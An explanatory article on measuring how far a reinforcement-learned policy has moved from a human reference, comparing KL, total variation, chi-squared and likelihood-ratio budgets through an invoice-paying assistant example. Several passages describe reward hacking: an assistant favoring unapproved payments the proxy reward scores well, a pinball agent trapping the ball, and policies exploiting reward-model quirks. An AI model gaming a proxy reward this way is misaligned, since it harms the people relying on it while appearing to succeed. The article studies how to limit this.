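# Measuring how far an improved policy has moved from human behavior

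## The human reference, the improved policy and the budget between them

An AI system can learn a job by copying people who already do it. Language models learn to write from human text, and some driving software learns from recordings of human drivers. Copying alone leaves the system roughly as good as the people it copies, so developers usually add a second stage in which they score what the system does and make the high-scoring choices more likely. This can also push the system into behavior that no person would show, some of it harmful. Developers therefore limit how far the system may move from where it started, which requires a way to measure how far it has moved. Several measures exist, and they can rank the same two changes in opposite orders.

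Suppose an AI office assistant learned to pay a company's invoices from records of the office staff. Each task takes 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the lookups, the messages to colleagues and the payment order. As long as the assistant behaves the way the staff do, it pays an unapproved account in one out of every million tasks. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

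### People, and a model of people

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* to treat a language model as a policy for summarizing articles. The same model is thus a policy over both tokens and complete answers, and its departure from human behavior can differ greatly between the two levels.

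The office staff also have a policy, in a loose sense. A clerk may handle the same invoice differently on two different mornings. The staff's behavior is the human reference. The company has only samples of this behavior, in its records of what the staff did, so nobody can read the probabilities directly. Developers therefore train a reference model to predict those records, and the model gives a probability for any action.

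The training, usually called *behavioral cloning*, raises the probability of whatever the person did next in each recorded situation. The standard justification, given in *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), is that raising the log-probability of the recorded actions is equivalent to minimizing the average KL divergence, defined below, between the demonstrator and the model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their reference model this way on Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries, from a filtered set of 123,169 posts. One weakness they noted is that the training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. If a model of the office staff is equally wrong about account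 numbers and about how to sign an email, the training penalizes both faults equally.

For chat assistants, the reference is often a step further from raw human records. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is usually a model already trained to follow instructions, or sometimes an earlier checkpoint from the same kind of training.

### One step of improvement

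Best-of-n sampling is the easiest kind of improvement to understand. The reference model drafts n answers to the same request, a program scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The model does not change. Lambert mentions related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each question. The method is crude, but *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proved it optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, among methods that sample and score, when success is measured by how often the chosen answer wins a comparison.

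The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. For the invoice assistant, it might combine how quickly invoices are paid with whether suppliers complain.

Suppose the reference model waits for a second signature on 60% of invoices and pays the other 40% the same day, and the proxy reward favors same-day payment. With four drafts, all four wait with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so the improved policy pays the same day on 87% of invoices, slightly more than twice as often as before. Suppose also that paying an unapproved account scores higher still, because the supplier gets its money at once and never complains. If one draft in a million contains such a payment, about four sets of four drafts in a million contain one, and the improved policy chooses that draft each time. Payments to unapproved accounts therefore become about four times as likely, an increase that same-day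 payment could not have matched because four times 40% is more than 100%.

Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, and it comes closest to n for rare answers that score very well. If the score had penalized unapproved payments, they would have become rarer. Developers can also make the change permanent by training the model on the winning drafts, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that this uses 10 to 30 or more drafts per request. Developers can then repeat the process from the new model. With sixteen drafts per round, three rounds can multiply an answer's probability by up to 16³ = 4,096, if training reproduces the winners faithfully.

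Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trying answers and scoring them, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference. Lambert derives the policy that this training would reach if it worked perfectly. That policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. If one answer scores 2.3β higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows tenfold. This too reweights answers the reference model could already give, but no fixed n caps the factor by which an answer's probability can grow.

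### Why developers limit the departure

A proxy reward is reliable over a limited range of behavior. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs on human choices among four answers, which in the simplest case all came from the starting model. They warned that if the policy became very different from that model, the reward model would be scoring answers unlike any it had learned from. When this happens, Lambert writes, quality tends to improve for a while and then decline, although the score keeps rising. In some cases the policy repeats rare tokens that raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model.

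Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, used three simulated tasks to test the effect of limiting how far a policy can move from human behavior. Agents that pursued only the proxy did well on it in all three tasks and poorly on the real aim. In a pinball game, for example, the agent that pursued the in-game score trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer in Carey's set-up did not want. Carey compared these agents with quantilizers, policies that imitate only the best-scoring fraction q of the human demonstrations, so that in theory no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the demonstrations. The quantilizers beat the pure optimizers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. The results are stronger evidence that optimization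 should be limited than that limited optimization improves on imitation.

Human conduct also has a known record of harm. The office has been making payments for years and knows roughly what its staff's mistakes cost. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates why that helps with a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected each one, but this may no longer hold if the pick isn't random.

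Carey turns this into a bound. Suppose the harm that the proxy reward leaves out, called the hidden cost, averages at most k per task under human behavior. If the improved policy makes no action more than M times as likely as it is under human behavior, its average hidden cost is at most M times k. For example, if an unapproved payment loses the company $50,000 and staff make one in every million tasks, the hidden cost averages 5 cents a task, and with M = 10 it can rise to at most 50 cents. The bound doesn't require anyone to list the possible mistakes in advance, but it does assume that the proxy reward omits only costs. If staff also do some good that the proxy reward omits, the improved policy might stop doing it, and the bound no longer holds when such benefits have no upper limit.

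None of this requires the staff's conduct to be exemplary. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) trust their human demonstrators only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue.

### Four measures of the departure

Here π is the improved policy, ρ is the reference model, and a is any possible action, which can be a single token or an entire task.

The **KL divergence** is the average, over what the improved policy does, of the log of how much likelier it made that action:

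KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / ρ(a)]

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7. Cohen and colleagues interpret the divergence in terms of an observer who sees the actions on the screen and wonders which of the two policies produced them. If the improved policy did, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for this that the observer can expect to collect.

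The **total variation distance** adds up plain differences in probability:

TV(π, ρ) = ½ Σ |π(a) − ρ(a)|

It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event.

The **chi-squared divergence** squares the differences and divides by the reference probability, so a change to a rare action counts for much more:

χ²(π‖ρ) = Σ [π(a) − ρ(a)]² / ρ(a)

The **maximum likelihood ratio** is the largest factor by which any action became likelier:

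M(π, ρ) = max π(a) / ρ(a)

Two examples from the invoice assistant show how differently these formulas weight a change in behavior. In the first, the assistant shifts to same-day payment under best-of-four. In the second, unapproved payments rise from one task in a million to one in a thousand. Each row treats a whole task as a single choice between two options.

| Change | KL (nats) | Total variation | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio |
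|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day payment, 40% to 87% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 2.2 |
| Unapproved payment, 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1,000 |

The change of habit is about 80 times larger than the change in unapproved payments by KL divergence, and about 470 times larger by total variation. The two are nearly equal by chi-squared, and the change in unapproved payments is about 460 times larger by the maximum ratio. The KL divergence for the payments is small because it multiplies the logarithm of the 1,000-fold increase, which is only 6.9, by the one-in-a-thousand chance that the payment happens, whereas the maximum ratio doesn't account for how often the action happens.

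Total variation makes an especially poor limit. A budget of 0.001 lets the assistant take any action on one task in a thousand, including one the staff have never taken. Cohen and colleagues proved that a policy that gets the most reward within such a budget raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy. Those are the actions a limit is supposed to hold back, and the result applies even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

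A cap on the ratio also bounds the other three measures, as *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) notes for KL and related measures. Capping those three does not bound the ratio, as the second row of the table shows. None of the four measures accounts for an action's consequences. The second row would be the same if the unapproved payment were instead an odd but harmless way to end an email, just as rare at the start and just as common afterwards.

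### Which way round the KL divergence runs

KL(π‖ρ) and KL(ρ‖π) are different quantities. If the staff use two filing methods equally often and the assistant drops one, KL(π‖ρ) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but KL(ρ‖π) is infinite because the improved policy gives no probability to a method the reference uses half the time. If the assistant instead matches the reference except in one task out of a thousand, where it does something the reference never does, KL(π‖ρ) is infinite and KL(ρ‖π) is only about 0.001 nats.

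Cohen and colleagues argue for putting the improved policy first, as in KL(π‖ρ), when the concern is new and harmful acts. If this divergence is finite, an outcome that is impossible under the reference is also impossible under the improved policy. Lambert reports that this direction is the most common penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The protection holds only if the reference gives the new act a probability of exactly zero. If the probability is 10⁻³⁰ instead, the divergence drops from infinity to 0.06 nats.

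Imitation training reduces the divergence in the other direction, KL(human‖model), which developers can evaluate from demonstrations. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that evaluating KL(model‖human) would need the demonstrator's own probabilities. A reference model can therefore do well in training and still give a little probability to things no staff member would do.

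Some developers put the reference first in the improvement stage too. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trains a driving policy against copies of itself for 20 billion steps, with a penalty that ties it to a model cloned from human driving. The penalty is KL(human model‖policy), computed in the situations that the policy itself gets into. It is large if the policy abandons a maneuver that human drivers use often, and small if the policy adds a new maneuver that it rarely uses.

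### A budget for the invoice assistant

The improvement budget is the limit on how far the improved policy may depart from the reference. Developers often impose it indirectly. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times the log-ratio from the reward, and in some runs they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, which was 8 nats in one experiment. Cohen and colleagues found that a fixed penalty no longer mattered once their agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, and that a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They instead built the limit into the policy itself, allowing it 10 or 20 nats for an entire conversation.

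Whoever sets such a budget for the invoice assistant wants to know which measure to use and whether a distance that looks small can still allow a large rise in the probability of the one-in-a-million payment. Prinster and colleagues ask nearly the same questions about retraining a safe policy. They ask which divergence is best and how much of it keeps the risk acceptable. They observe that researchers have studied the choice of divergence at length, but the amount is typically left to tuning.

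## Per-token KL divergence

A language model writes one token at a time, so developers can compare an improved policy with its reference at every token. To get the per-token KL divergence, they apply the formula for KL(π‖ρ) to the two models' next-token probabilities and average the results over many positions. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes KL penalties as ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models.

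### Computing the average

Developers give the improved policy a set of prompts, let it answer them, and then run both models over each finished answer. At every position the two models receive the same preceding text, and each returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The KL divergence between these two lists is the divergence at that position. The per-token KL is the mean over all positions:

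per-token KL = mean over prompts x, answers y from π, and positions t of KL( π(·|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ ρ(·|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Suppose the invoice assistant chooses between paying the same day and waiting at one of the 1,000 tokens in a task, and otherwise writes exactly as the reference model does. The divergence is 0.48 nats at that token and zero at the other 999, so the per-token KL is 0.00048 nats. If the only change is that unapproved payments rise from one task in a million to one in a thousand, and that choice is also made at a single token, the per-token KL is 0.000006 nats.

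The result depends on what goes into the average. If no prompt in the set involves a supplier who asks to change its bank details, the assistant can handle such requests in a completely new way without affecting the result. The text before each token comes from the improved policy's own answers, so each situation counts in proportion to how often that policy gets into it. The result also depends on how the tokens are averaged. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens with a KL of 0.05 nats at each, and another has 900 tokens with 0.01 nats at each. The mean over all 1,000 tokens is 0.014 nats, but taking the mean within each answer first gives 0.03. Adding up the per-token values in an answer instead of averaging them gives the trajectory KL, the subject of the next section.

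### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact calculation needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory. Many training programs therefore keep only the two probabilities of the token that the policy actually chose. If w is the ratio of those probabilities, π(a)/ρ(a), the common estimates are:

- the plain log ratio, ln w
- the squared estimate, ½(ln w)²
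- the variance-reduced estimate, ln w + 1/w − 1

At the token where the assistant decides when to pay, they give these values in nats:

| Estimate | Assistant pays same day (87% of tasks) | Assistant waits (13% of tasks) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log ratio | 0.78 | −1.53 | 0.48 |
| Squared | 0.30 | 1.17 | 0.42 |
| Variance-reduced | 0.24 | 2.10 | 0.48 |
| Exact sum over both options | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

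A KL divergence is never negative, but the plain estimate is negative whenever the sampled token is more likely under the reference model than under the policy. These cases balance out over many samples, but in a small batch they can make the overall estimate negative. The squared estimate is never negative, but it is slightly wrong on average. The variance-reduced estimate, which John Schulman popularized in a blog post, is never negative and is correct on average.

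The variance-reduced estimate does not always have lower variance than the plain one. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found it more accurate in a simulation with 100 possible actions. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the opposite for GPT-2, a small language model, after training it to write positive movie reviews. They applied the formulas to whole reviews, where the true divergence was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the plain estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, while the variance-reduced one had a standard deviation of 2.54 and averaged only 6.28. This happened because the trained model occasionally wrote a negative review that was far more likely under the original model, which made the term 1/w enormous. The problem should be smaller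 for single tokens, because the ratio for a whole review is the product of the ratios for all its tokens.

Amini and colleagues proposed a better estimate, which uses a standard statistical technique called Rao-Blackwellization. It still samples the text, but at each position it computes the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary, as in the last row of the table. They proved that this estimate is right on average and never noisier than the plain one. In the movie-review test, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. It adds little computation because the model already computes the full list of probabilities to choose a token. They also trained 18 models with each estimate, at various penalty strengths. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the new estimate.

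For rare actions the difference can be much larger. Suppose the invoice assistant has changed in both ways at once, at separate tokens. With the plain estimate, the change in payment timing alone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.78 nats per task, about 130 times the 0.006 nats that the unapproved payments contribute. Averaging this noise down to 0.006 nats would take about 17,000 tasks. The exact calculation shows the 0.006 nats in every task, even if the sample contains no unapproved payments. This works only if every task reaches the token where such a payment becomes possible. If that happens only after an unusual email, the sample must include a task with that email.

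### Turning the estimate into a penalty

A program can multiply the estimated divergence by the penalty strength β and subtract the result from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did. It can instead add the penalty to the loss, which training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. Tang and Munos showed that this second method often penalizes something other than the divergence, or nothing at all.

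The plain log ratio is ln π(a) − ln ρ(a). Differentiating it with respect to the policy's parameters removes the second term, because the reference model ρ is fixed. Minimizing the first term lowers the probability of whichever token the policy chose, regardless of what the reference model would have done. These changes cancel on average, so the penalty adds only noise to the gradient. The correct gradient also includes the effect of the policy's parameters on which tokens are chosen, which differentiating the estimate leaves out.

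Adding the variance-reduced estimate to the loss keeps the policy near the reference, but on average it reduces KL(ρ‖π) at each token instead of KL(π‖ρ). This is the form used in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. The substitution weakens the limit on new behavior. For the rise in unapproved payments, KL(π‖ρ) is 0.006 nats and KL(ρ‖π) is only 0.001. The squared estimate gives the correct adjustment at each token, even though it is a biased estimate of the distance. All of these per-token losses ignore how a token affects the divergence at later positions by changing the text that follows.

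Shah and colleagues tested the plain and variance-reduced estimates in both places. They trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems:

| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log ratio | Stable | Unstable in many runs |
| Variance-reduced | Partial or complete collapse | Stable |

Only the plain estimate in the reward gives the correct adjustment on average. It also produced better models than the variance-reduced estimate in the loss. With β at 0.05, the Qwen model showed relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were not part of its training. The plain estimate in the reward also did better with the Llama model, but the larger gain there was in mathematics.

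The error may matter little when the policy stays close to its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math with a weak penalty, and the correct and reversed versions reached about the same reward at the same divergence. They also trained a small model to imitate a much larger one. The small model started far from its target, and the reversed version did little to reduce the intended divergence. Neither experiment measured rare actions, which can make the two directions differ greatly even when both divergences are small.

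### The mean and the maximum

Suppose a supplier asks to change its bank details in one task out of 10,000, and the assistant's probabilities have changed only in that situation, with a KL divergence of 1 nat at a single token. The maximum over all situations is 1 nat, but the mean is 0.0001 nats per task, or 0.0000001 per token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, used an example of this form to prove that a limit on the average cannot limit the maximum, because the changed situation can always be rare enough to keep the average under the limit.

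The theory that inspired these limits used the maximum. Schulman and colleagues introduced trust-region policy optimization (TRPO) in 2015 to solve a practical problem. A learner wants to know whether a change to its policy will raise the reward, but its data come from the old policy. The old data give a good estimate for small changes and a poor one for large changes, so the learner should stay within a "trust region" around the old policy. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the guarantee to language models:

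true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2ξT(T − 1)·D²

Here T is the number of tokens in an answer, ξ is the largest possible size of the reward, and D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new next-token probabilities in any situation. The policy is sure to improve if the estimated improvement exceeds the last term.

That term grows with roughly the square of the length. In an example from Li and colleagues, with 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at any token, the traditional bound allows an error of up to 1,677. The reward can be no higher than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Their own bounds reduce the figure to between 4 and 8, which is still too large to be useful here. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of the problem to treating all positions alike. A change in an early token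 affects more of the text that follows, so the paper's method weights the limit by position and adds a cumulative budget for the text so far.

Qi and colleagues also proved a guarantee that uses an average instead of the maximum, which they consider tighter for long answers. This is consistent with the proof by Li and colleagues. Limiting the average divergence can protect the average reward, because a situation that arises once in 10,000 tasks barely affects that reward. But the policy could still behave badly in that situation, which matters to the company if the supplier's email is a fraud.

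In practice the penalty is nearly always a mean. For example, the objective that Shah and colleagues describe subtracts an expected divergence and has no term that depends on the worst situation. Nobody can compute the true maximum for a language model because there are too many possible texts to check. As a substitute, Li and colleagues use the largest divergence within each sampled answer and exclude the whole answer from training if that value exceeds a threshold. This catches a large change that the mean would dilute, but only if the sample contains it.

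PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the standard successor to TRPO, compares only the chosen token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated the data. If the ratio of the two has moved from 1 by more than a set fraction, often 20%, PPO stops rewarding any further move in that direction. Qi and colleagues argue that this restricts the wrong changes. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 triggers the limit because it is a 100-fold increase, even though it moves far less probability than a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which is within the limit. When they replaced the ratio with an estimate of the total variation or KL divergence, training became more stable and mathematics scores improved.

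The change makes sense for their aim of efficient learning. Someone worried about unapproved payments would want the opposite, because they need the limit to catch a 100-fold increase in a rare action. Even so, PPO's rule gives limited protection, because it compares each policy with a recent version of itself. A token can become 100 times more likely over many updates without a large jump in any one of them, so measuring the total increase requires a comparison with the original reference.

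### Reasoning training with and without the penalty

Much of the reinforcement learning research of 2025 and 2026 trains models on math and programming problems, with rewards based on checking the final answer. GRPO typically includes a KL penalty against a reference model, but DAPO, a widely used variant from 2025, removes it. DAPO also lets a token's probability rise by 28%, instead of the usual 20%, before the PPO-style limit applies.

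The case for the penalty is weaker here than for the invoice assistant. A program that compares a number with the known solution works equally well on any answer, whereas a reward model trained on human preferences becomes unreliable on unfamiliar ones. The penalty can also hold back learning. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, smaller values of β led to higher scores in both stable set-ups.

They did find one benefit, which is that a weak penalty, with β at 0.005, stabilized runs that failed without it when the answers came from a version of the model several updates old. Large training runs often generate answers this way, which can make learning unstable. They add that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty. If each reset adopts a recent version of the policy as the new reference, the measured divergence starts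 again from zero, and a budget defined by it no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

An answer checker doesn't evaluate the rest of a model's behavior. If the invoice assistant is trained without a KL penalty because a program can verify that each invoice was paid, nothing in its training discourages it from paying unapproved accounts.

### A few tokens can carry the whole change

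*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, examined token by token what such training changes. It compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning, one from DAPO and the other from SimpleRL, a project that used GRPO. The improved models generated 32 answers per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers then computed the next-token probabilities of the base and improved models at each position of those answers.

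The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of KL. This is the average of the KL divergences from each model to an equal mixture of the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning. It is the same whichever model comes first and can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The reference is a base model trained on large amounts of text, not people solving AIME problems, so the result shows how reinforcement learning changed the model but doesn't directly measure how human the trained model is.

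Divergence was near zero at more than 98% of token positions under SimpleRL and more than 83% under DAPO, even though DAPO trained without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed many more positions. The changes from reinforcement learning were largest on average near the start of an answer and rose slightly again at the end.

Even where the divergence was above 0.1, the improved model's top token was usually one that was already likely under the base model. It was among the base model's top three tokens at over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% under the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

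To find out whether these few positions mattered, Meng and colleagues let the base model write an answer while the improved model looked on. Wherever the divergence exceeded a small threshold, the improved model chose the next token, and then the base model carried on. They also did the reverse, with the base model choosing a few tokens in the improved model's answers. For AIME 2024, the table gives the number of swaps that actually changed a token:

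| Experiment | Tokens changed per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL's choices in base answers | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base choices in SimpleRL's answers | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO's choices in base answers | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base choices in DAPO's answers | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

About 4% of the tokens were enough to transfer SimpleRL's entire gain, and replacing 29 tokens removed it. On AIME 2025, 13 tokens raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7%. DAPO's larger gain required more changes. The improved model chose the token 75 times per answer in that experiment, but the count of 38 leaves out the swaps in which both models chose the same token.

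Accuracy rose and fell gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain did not depend on one decisive token. The base model's substitutes were mostly plausible and often meant the same thing as the tokens they replaced, but they changed how the rest of the solution developed. No one could have listed the important tokens in advance. The word "the" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models barely differed in most of the places where it appeared.

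In *Rebellious Student*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured the KL divergence between a model with the solution in its prompt and the same model without it. They saw a similar pattern, with small divergence at most tokens and large divergence at a few where the choice strongly affected the outcome.

It is less clear whether the important positions deserve more weight in training. Meng and colleagues tried emphasizing tokens with high divergence, and the average score on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Emphasizing tokens with low divergence instead raised it to 44.9%, so the gain cannot be credited to the focus on high-divergence tokens.

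The swaps do show that an average is a poor guide to the effect of a change. SimpleRL's 38 tokens came from answers of roughly 1,000 tokens. If the KL divergence were 0.5 nats at each of those 38 tokens and zero at the rest, the per-token KL would be 0.019 nats. A model that differed by 0.019 nats at every token, perhaps through a slight preference for certain synonyms, would have the same average. A budget on the mean can't distinguish the two models, although one has tripled its accuracy and the other may have changed only its style.

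The spread of the divergence across tokens helps reveal such changes. When Meng and colleagues followed a smaller model through DAPO training, the 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence grew faster than the lower ones, a sign that the change was concentrated in a few tokens. Percentiles still do not show the supplier's request for new bank details, which affects one token in ten million. They would not show the unapproved payments either, even with the decisive token in every task, because a rise in that token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.0003 nats. This is far below the 0.01 under which the researchers classed a token as barely changed. Their main analysis would have excluded the rise entirely, because they kept only the most likely tokens at each position, up to a combined probability of 70%.

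## Divergence over whole trajectories and the states they reach

A per-token average can be the same for a short task and a long one, but small differences can add up to more over the long one. These differences can also leave the company's accounts in a state that the staff would have avoided. Trajectory KL measures how differences accumulate by comparing the probabilities of whole episodes, such as a full answer or a finished payment task. An occupancy measure records how often a policy reaches each state, regardless of the path it takes.

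### Adding up the tokens

Because the probability of an answer y is a product over its tokens, the log of the ratio between two policies is a sum:

ln[π(y) / ρ(y)] = Σₜ ln[π(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / ρ(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Averaging the left side over the answers that π writes gives the trajectory KL. On the right side, averaging over the next token while holding the earlier text fixed gives the KL divergence at that position. The result is the *chain rule*:

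trajectory KL = mean over answers y from π of Σₜ KL( π(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ ρ(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

At 0.01 nats per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a trajectory KL of 10 nats. A single token gives an observer almost no evidence about which of the two models wrote the answer, since e^0.01 is about 1.01. But if the observer starts with even odds, the whole answer typically raises them to about 22,000 to 1 (e¹⁰) in favor of the model that wrote it.

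The chain rule also holds for tasks with tools. When the assistant sends a query to the bank, the probability of each possible reply depends on the query and what came before it, not on which policy sent it. That probability is the same for π and ρ, so it cancels in the ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the assistant's own tokens.

A per-token budget allows more total divergence on longer tasks. At 0.01 nats per token, it permits 1 nat over 100 tokens and 100 nats over 10,000. A budget for the whole conversation, such as the 10 or 20 nats that Cohen, Hutter and colleagues allowed, leaves less for each token as the conversation grows.

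Other measures grow much faster with length. If every token can become 1.01 times as likely, a 1,000-token answer can become 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. A chi-squared divergence of 0.02 at every token compounds to about 400 million for the whole answer. When the changes are small, that per-token divergence corresponds to a KL divergence of roughly 0.01 nats.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

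Best-of-n sampling selects whole answers, so trajectory KL suits it well. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by nFⁿ⁻¹, where F is the share of the reference model's drafts that score no higher than that answer. With ten drafts (n = 10), the best possible answer becomes 10 times as likely, and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about 50 times less likely.

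The KL divergence is the average of ln(nFⁿ⁻¹) over the winning drafts. The winner is the highest of n random draws, for which ln F averages −1/n, so the formula is:

KL(best-of-n ‖ ρ) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists similar formulas for other divergences, which yield the rest of this table:

| Drafts | KL(π‖ρ), nats | KL(ρ‖π), nats | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio |
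|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 | 499 | 1,000 |

Increasing the number of drafts from 10 to 1,000 adds only 4.5 nats to the usual KL divergence, but it increases the chi-squared divergence more than a hundredfold. According to the formula, the 10 nats above equal the divergence from choosing the best of about 60,000 drafts.

Distances measured from successive references don't add up to the total distance from the original model. If each round of retraining is faithful and the score stays the same, three rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to one round of best-of-4,096, which is 7.3 nats from the original model. A developer who measures each round from its own starting point would record 1.8 nats three times, for a total of 5.5.

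Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula is accurate when every answer is improbable, as is usual for long texts. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error for 1,000 drafts is at most 0.002 nats. The bound is loose when the best answer is already likely, because further drafts mostly repeat it. If the reference model chooses between two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 drafts. Beirami and colleagues propose a corrected estimate that uses the reference model's probability for the winning answer.

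The invoice assistant's shift to same-day payment under best-of-four has a divergence of 0.48 nats, less than the 0.64 in the table, because many drafts make the same choice and get the same score. If the score also broke these ties, perhaps by favoring shorter emails, the divergence over whole texts would rise to 0.64 nats, but the payment decisions would be the same. Trajectory KL includes every change in the text, whether or not it affects the company.

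### How small errors compound

If the assistant opens the wrong supplier's record, everything it does afterwards may be wrong too, and it may have no examples of how the staff would recover. Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much mistakes like this can compound, and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) explains the result. An imitator may err on a fraction ε of its actions in situations the demonstrator reaches. If it acts alone for T steps, it may reach other situations, and the bound on its errors rises to T²ε.

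For example, suppose a payment task has 100 steps and the assistant errs on one step in 10,000 as long as it has made no earlier mistake. About one task in 100 then contains a first mistake, on average halfway through. If every later step is also wrong, the assistant makes about 0.5 wrong steps per task, compared with 0.01 if one mistake didn't lead to others. The T²ε bound is 1. Ross and Bagnell also devised a training method that reduces the bound to Tε, or 0.01, in environments where the imitator can approximately recover from a mistake.

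Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtained a better bound by comparing whole trajectories. They used the squared Hellinger distance, which for two distributions P and Q over trajectories τ is:

D²(P, Q) = Σ [√P(τ) − √Q(τ)]²

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no trajectory in common. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most 4R·D², where R is the largest total reward available in an episode. The number of steps doesn't appear in this bound because the proof depends only on whether the two policies disagree anywhere in the episode. An episode with a disagreement can lose at most R, however many mistakes follow. The bound can still grow with T, because R does if every step carries its own reward.

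Ordinary imitation training also limits this distance, because maximizing the probability of the recorded actions amounts to fitting the distribution of whole trajectories. Foster and colleagues proved that the squared distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The distance doesn't have to grow with the length of the episode if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.

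The guarantee is weaker for people, whose choices are partly random. The main term in the bound becomes √(6σ²D²), where σ² measures how much this randomness affects the reward. If R is 1 and D² is 0.0001, the bound for a consistent demonstrator is 0.0004, but the main term for a variable one can reach 0.024. The results also assume that the model can represent the demonstrator exactly. If it can't, a small error rate per step can again produce a loss that grows with the length of the task.

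The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Foster and colleagues trained imitators of a simulated two-legged walker and of a program that plays the Atari game Beamrider, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps. Longer episodes did not make the imitators noticeably worse relative to the demonstrator. In a third task, a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, and its performance declined as the sequences got longer, which Foster and colleagues attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy.

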